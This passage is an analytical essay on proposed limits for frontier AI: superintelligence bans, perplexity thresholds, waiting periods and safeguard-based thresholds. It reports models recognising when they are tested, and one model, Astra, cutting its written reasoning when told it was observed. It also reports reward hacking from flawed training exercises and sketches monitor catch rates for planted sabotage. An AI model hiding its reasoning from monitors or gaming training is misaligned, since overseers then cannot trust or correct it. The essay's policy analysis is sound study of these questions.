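METR suspected that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but it still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. That is reasonable for an early warning, which should come before the danger. But it means the threshold marks a convenient place to start worrying rather than the place where something new begins.

### Lines against superintelligence

Some proposals claim a difference in kind. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would need "special treatment" because it would be more powerful than any earlier technology. They wanted an international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, to oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. Companies could build models below a "significant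 capability threshold" without licences or audits, but the three did not say where that threshold was. They also suggested a collective agreement, backed by a new organisation of this sort, to limit how much AI capability could grow in a year. That limit would not require a difference in kind.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The statement defined superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The reason for caution about such AI is easy to see, but the definition works badly as a trigger, because an AI that surpassed every human at hacking, biology and persuasion but kept failing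 at simple visual puzzles might not meet it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. Banning precursors makes sense if people may not recognise superintelligence until after somebody has built it. But a trait that appears well before superintelligence may have appeared already, as the magazine Reason objected in November in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Supporters could answer that they would choose a later trait, but any list of traits involves a trade-off, because later traits leave less time to act.

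Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, a process that could at least have a critical point. But a ban covering only systems that build their successors entirely by themselves would come late, since by August 2026 AI was already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only broad direction from people.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published a proposal by Altman and Brockman for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. Altman and Brockman argue that even an AI that shares our aims perfectly might be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. They want developers to have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. For the first threshold, they suggest testing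 whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

Altman and Brockman propose measuring capability by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". The comparison is unfortunate because an IQ score ranks a person against other people, with 130 above about 98% of them. A log-perplexity of 0.76 measures how well a model predicts OpenAI's code, not how it compares with a person. Altman and Brockman would need something else to connect this measure to their principle, which is about people.

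### Pachocki's limits and Kaplan's objections

Their measure comes from an article by Jakub Pachocki that OpenAI had published eight days earlier. He proposes that companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He wants the industry to agree on the first limit and the milestone for passing it, but proposes no number for either.

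Pachocki's best argument for using perplexity is that it does not require knowing the dangers in advance. A threshold for biological weapons or hacking covers a danger that people have already identified, and the benchmarks for it soon go out of date. Pachocki thinks that progress in pretraining will stay informative as those tests change. He expects new abilities as perplexity falls further, although he does not know which. Over the same range, he also expects the usual methods of checking models to get worse and models to recognise more often when they are being tested. He claims that a difference in kind is likely somewhere ahead, without tying it to a particular perplexity, which is a reason to stop and look before going much further.

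Kaplan agrees that the industry needs shared measures but doubts that loss can serve as the limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out his three objections. First, loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3. Second, loss is easy to manipulate, because a developer can train a model so that its loss looks worse without making the model weaker. Third, a limit on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is the riskier stage. A badly designed reinforcement learning exercise can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. Anthropic uses thousands of these exercises and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

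Kaplan offers some evidence for this last point. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's models with more pretraining get lower (better) scores on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautions that the larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, which could produce the same trend.

Pachocki had already conceded the first objection in his article, where he asked for perplexity "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan are closer than the headlines suggest. The other measurements Kaplan wants include capability indexes for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and figures on how much AI is speeding up research. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies.

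A rule that uses two measures can stop a model that crosses either limit, or only one that crosses both. If the limits are a loss of 0.88 and an index score of 145, GPT-4.5 crosses only the loss limit, with a loss of 0.876 and a score of 137, and o3 crosses only the score limit, with a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. An "either" rule would stop both models, while a "both" rule would stop neither. "Either" is the better choice for a rule meant to give people time to check. It also makes manipulation harder, since the developer would have to disguise the model on every measure.

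### Waiting periods

A rule can also limit the speed of AI development without capping how capable a model may be. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. In a follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed a law that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, companies would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

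The comparison with a reactor is apt, because a delay between rounds does slow a chain reaction, but the effect here is small. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, Gould and Bostock calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The result depends on one forecasting model, but the reason for it is simple and would probably hold in others.

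Critics found the proposal much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is, and who should stop the car rather than slow down a little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

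Häggström's image is a good argument against relying on a speed limit to prevent a disaster at a hidden edge. It assumes that there is an edge, and that the driver can stop without another driver overtaking him. Amodei denies the second assumption, while Lifland's proposed agreement is meant to make it true. If the danger instead grows gradually and safety research can reduce it, slowing down helps, and the dispute is about how much.

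Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether the company keeps to its 14-day waiting period. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt, and the company decides which work qualifies. Much research serves both safety and capability, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful. To avoid drawing a line between models, the waiting period relies on one between kinds of research that is at least as blurred.

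The number of days is also a stipulation, but it can be based on how long testing takes. If the tests people want to run on a new model take eight weeks, 60 days is a sensible wait and 14 is too short. Anthropic describes its shorter wait as an experiment, and nobody has published a list of checks that can be finished in two weeks but not in one.

### Does proof of safeguards replace a fixed line?

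The table sets the lines side by side, with a last column on what determines their exact place.

| Line | What it measures | What that stands in for | Does it claim a difference in kind? | What fixes its exact place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | Computing power | Ability, and through it danger | No, or only indirectly | A round number |
| Company ability thresholds | Tests of particular abilities | Expected harm | Sometimes, in the wording | The company's judgement |
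| Fivefold rule | Growth in an index | AI speeding up AI research | No | OpenAI's wording |
| Bans on superintelligence | Comparison with all human beings | Loss of human control | Yes | Nothing exact |
| Pachocki's limits | Prediction error and other measures | Abilities nobody has foreseen | Expects one, at an unknown point | Not yet agreed |
| Waiting periods | Days since training | Time to check the model | No | A choice, which tests could inform |

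The thresholds with exact numbers have weak reasons for those numbers, while the best-justified proposals don't give any. We would expect this if nobody has yet found a point where the danger rises abruptly. Proposals that tie progress to safeguards are the most interesting attempt to avoid this problem. They put the threshold where developers can no longer show that they can control a system, so its position would depend on what people are worried about. If monitoring improved, there would be a good reason for the threshold to rise, and it would.

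This would still require someone to choose a pass mark. Suppose a company plants acts of sabotage in its models' work and measures what share its monitors catch. They catch 99% when the model's loss is 0.76, 97% at 0.74, 94% at 0.72 and 80% at 0.70. With a pass mark of 95%, the company would stop at a loss of about 0.727, and with a pass mark of 90%, at about 0.714. At the recent pace of OpenAI's models, those two points are about one month apart. If the catch rate instead fell by only one percentage point for each 0.02 of loss, they would be about eight months apart.

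If the safeguard fails abruptly, the choice of pass mark matters little, and the line is close to principled because almost any reasonable standard would put it in the same place. If the safeguard fails slowly, the choice matters a great deal, and the line is a stipulation, though an honest one, since everyone can see what they would be accepting. Companies could find out which case they are in by measuring how their monitors perform on each new model, and they could publish the results without revealing much about how they train their models.

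Tying the limit to human ability adds less. It explains why people should worry, but the rule would still need a fixed human baseline, and even an exact baseline would not show that a system just within the limit was under control. Altman and Brockman's second principle could be nearly as effective without the first.

The greater weakness is that the evidence about safeguards gets worse as the models get better. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, gives the example of OpenAI's Astra, which recognised about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. A strict reading of Altman and Brockman's principle would make this a reason to stop, because the developer has not shown that its model is safe. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether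 Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI had earlier paused its largest training run for several weeks to improve security. But its safety framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, and a threshold relaxed for that reason no longer depends on what the safeguards can do.
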